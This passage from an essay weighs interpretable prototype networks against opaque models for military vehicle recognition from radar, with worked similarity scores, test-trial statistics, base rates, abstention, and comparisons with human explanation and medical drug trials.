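For the image itself, the best-known interpretable design is the prototype network, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a team that included Rudin, first tried on birds. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each described by a list of numbers. The prototype network also stores ten prototypes for each class. Each prototype is the list of numbers for a patch of a real training image, so a person can look at the patch. For every prototype, the software finds the closest cell in the new picture and turns the distance *d* into a similarity:

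```
similarity = ln( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )
```

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A class's score is a weighted sum of its similarities. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head had a similarity of 6.499 to a stored head of that species, and its wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a stored wing.

In an invented example, the vehicle can be one of two types, a BMP-2 or a friendly American Bradley. Each type has three prototypes with a weight of 1, and ε is 0.0001.

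| Prototype | Type | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret | BMP-2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| Road wheels | BMP-2 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Dry grass beside the hull | BMP-2 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| **Total** | **BMP-2** | | **7.70** |
| Turret | Bradley | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Road wheels | Bradley | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Rear door | Bradley | 1 | 0.69 |
| **Total** | **Bradley** | | **5.49** |

The system labels the vehicle a BMP-2 only because of the grass. Without that row, the BMP-2 total is 3.09 and the label changes to Bradley. These numbers are the actual calculation, not an outside estimate of it, so a reviewer who finds a patch of grass among the prototypes can delete it before anyone uses the system. This is an advantage over a heat map, which would have revealed the problem only if someone had an image with the right grass in it and was suspicious enough to check.

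On 200 species of bird, the prototype networks scored between 3.5 points below and 2.9 points above the networks they were built on. On 196 models of car, the difference was at most about 3 points. However, *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype models, concludes that their accuracy is still not competitive with that of opaque models and that training them is slower and less stable.

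The survey also questions how readable the models are. Prototypes sometimes capture background, and in one classifier of skin lesions a prototype showed coloured patches that appeared only in images of harmless lesions. A reviewer can catch that, but it is harder to know what a match means, because the software does not indicate whether two patches are close in shape, colour or texture. One bird model gave similarity scores of 0.96 or more to pairs of patches that people may not find alike at all. Everything before the comparison is still an ordinary network, so a reviewer can follow the addition in the table but not how the network produces the distances.

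Radar adds a difficulty because a patch of bright dots means little to most people. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) instead breaks a network's internal features into a few components that correspond to ways in which objects scatter radar waves. In one setting the classifier receives seven weights, and their pattern differs visibly between types of target. A radar specialist could probably learn something from this pattern, but the officer with a minute to spare would still need the specialist to interpret it. Only two of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed dealt with text, so a headquarters that wanted to replace its language model with an interpretable one would have nothing comparable to buy.

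Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require suppliers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. It seems easy to defend for military purchases, since it costs little and forces suppliers to try building an interpretable model.

However, part of Rudin's argument does not apply to war. Rudin argues that a well-designed model is hard to manipulate even when people can read it, because the way to improve a credit score, for example, should be to become more creditworthy. But an enemy who learns that the recogniser relies on the turret can cover the turret with a tarpaulin without making the vehicle any less hostile. Keeping the model secret helps only until the enemy captures a copy.

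### How many clean trials are enough

The remaining proposal leaves the network opaque and measures what it does. The error that matters most here is labelling a friendly or civilian vehicle "hostile". If the network makes this error with probability *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a single error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Before testers claim that the true rate is below some limit, they need enough trials that a network exactly at the limit would rarely produce a clean record. With the usual threshold of 5%:

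```
(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,   so   n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),   which is roughly 3 / p
```

| Claimed error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

A single error among the trials raises the number needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473.

The trials have to be independent, and radar images seldom are. Suppose the testers took 300 images of only ten civilian trucks, and the network gets a given truck either right every time or wrong every time. The 300 images then amount to only ten trials, and if the network makes no errors, the testers can conclude only that its error rate is probably below about 26%.

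Even if a 1% error rate is accurate, the share of alarms that are right depends on how many of the vehicles in the area are hostile. In a district with 1,000 civilian vehicles and ten hostile ones, a network that wrongly flags 1% of the civilians and catches every enemy will raise about 20 alarms, half of them false. On a stretch of front with 100 hostile vehicles and ten civilian ones, nearly every alarm from the same network will be right. An officer who gets only the error rate from a test report therefore can't tell how far to trust an alarm.

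The calculation also assumes that vehicles in use resemble vehicles in the trials. If the testers worked only in open desert, their 299 successes are no evidence about woodland. Suppose the error rate is 1% in the desert and 40% among trees. If a fifth of the vehicles are among trees, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8%. A jump of this size is plausible, because the radar networks that Shaya tested lost most of their accuracy when the scene changed. The share of unfamiliar cases depends on chance in most civilian uses, but in war the enemy can influence it. An enemy who discovers the weakness can make civilian traffic and military convoys both take the forest road, which raises the overall error rate to 40%.

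Testers can respond by varying the conditions, with new ground, new angles, mud, netting and decoys. But each combination of conditions needs its own trials. Ten kinds of ground, five ranges of angle and four kinds of weather make 200 combinations, and 299 clean trials in each come to 59,800. Nobody is likely to run that many for every software update, so the tests will have gaps.

### Declining to answer

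Abstention is meant to cover some of the gaps. When an image is too unfamiliar, the software passes it to a person instead of labeling it. A softmax score is a poor guide to when this should happen, because it depends only on the differences between the raw outputs. Outputs of 2.6 for "BMP-2" and 0 for "Bradley" give "BMP-2" a score of 0.93, and so do outputs of 12.6 and 10. The first pair could mean that the vehicle only faintly resembles either type, and the second that it strongly resembles both.

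Elhadri and colleagues describe a prototype network, PIP-Net, that keeps this information. It only adds evidence for a class, so if no prototype matches, every total stays near zero and the software can abstain. Still, they find in their survey that prototype models are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. If a model has grass among its prototypes, an unknown vehicle parked on familiar grass would also produce a good match, and the model would not abstain when it should.

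An analyst must also review the images on which the software abstains. If it abstains on 30% of 2,000 images a day and each takes three minutes to review, that is 30 hours of work a day. An enemy can add to this work by covering vehicles with odd shapes. That failure is tolerable for civilians, but it lets some of the vehicles through.

A commander can limit where and when the recogniser is used without relying on the network to detect unfamiliar inputs. The commander can switch it on only in the desert sector where testers tried it, only for the two hours of an expected attack, and only while the drone's angle stays within the tested range. Legal reviews of weapons are similarly limited, normally covering only the intended circumstances of use. Under such a limit, the recogniser would not have labelled the vehicle at the edge of the wood, and the officer would have had to identify it another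 way. The pressure to relax the limit will be greatest when the enemy moves into the woods, where the test results no longer apply.

### People cannot explain themselves either

These precautions may look excessive, since armies already rely on soldiers whose brains nobody can read. In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a lawyer and US Army reservist, collects evidence that people are poor at explaining their own decisions. In one experiment, subjects chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly gave them the other picture. Subjects detected only 25% of the swaps. In the other cases, they readily explained a choice they had not made, saying, for instance, that they liked the earrings. In another experiment, students who had memorised the words "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and none of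 them mentioned the words as a reason.

Kovite gives military examples too. In 2011, US soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they took for armed men building a fighting position. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this probably shaped what they saw.

The comparison is right that an officer's stated reasons are no more certain to be the real ones than a language model's, so it would be unfair to hold the recogniser to a standard of explanation that a person doing its job could not meet. Kovite herself, though, favours explainable AI, which she expects to be easier to correct than people if DARPA's research succeeds. That research programme has since ended with mixed results. Kovite's suggestion that a well-designed algorithm would have avoided the attack on the girls is a guess,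 since a network trained on pictures of fighters with slung rifles might have made the same mistake.

The comparison is weakest on how errors spread. Two soldiers looking at the same vehicle have different eyes, memories and moods, so one may catch the other's mistake. Two hundred drones with the same network will all make the same mistake. Armies have long used decoys to fool soldiers, but a trick that works on one sentry may fail on the next. A soldier can also use information they weren't trained to handle, such as a radio message that an allied unit with BMP-2s has just arrived. The recogniser cannot use that message unless somebody has built a way to enter it.

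### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Medicine is a better precedent for trusting results without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody knew how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could, on the theory that this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Some medical ethicists conclude that testing matters more than explaining, and that a general preference for simpler but less accurate systems would lead to more deaths.

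*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system even to a more accurate opaque one, which gives designers a reason to build it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. A military that applied this distinction would treat a weapon that attacks on its own more strictly than a recognition system whose labels an officer can check.

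The medical argument is right that a plausible reason cannot replace a trial. An officer learns less from reading "turret and road wheels match BMP-2" than from reading that the recogniser was wrong twice in 600 trials on this kind of ground. Regulators also approve a medicine for particular conditions and doses, and a recogniser could carry a similar label, such as "tracked vehicles, open desert, radar angle 15 to 30 degrees".

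But a recogniser may change with next week's update, whereas an approved drug stays the same molecule. Medical researchers can also follow patients for years and count who recovers, while an army often can't find out whether it hit the right vehicle. Most importantly, an enemy can study the recogniser and look for a way round it. The nearest medical parallel is probably a bacterium that evolves resistance to an antibiotic. Doctors can't rely for ever on the original trial, so laboratories keep testing new samples and hospitals change drugs when the old ones fail. An army would need to do the same with its recogniser, using fresh images from the current front and a team whose job is to fool it. It would have less time to respond, because a tank crew can put up a new kind of netting in an afternoon, while resistance usually takes months or years to spread through a population of bacteria.
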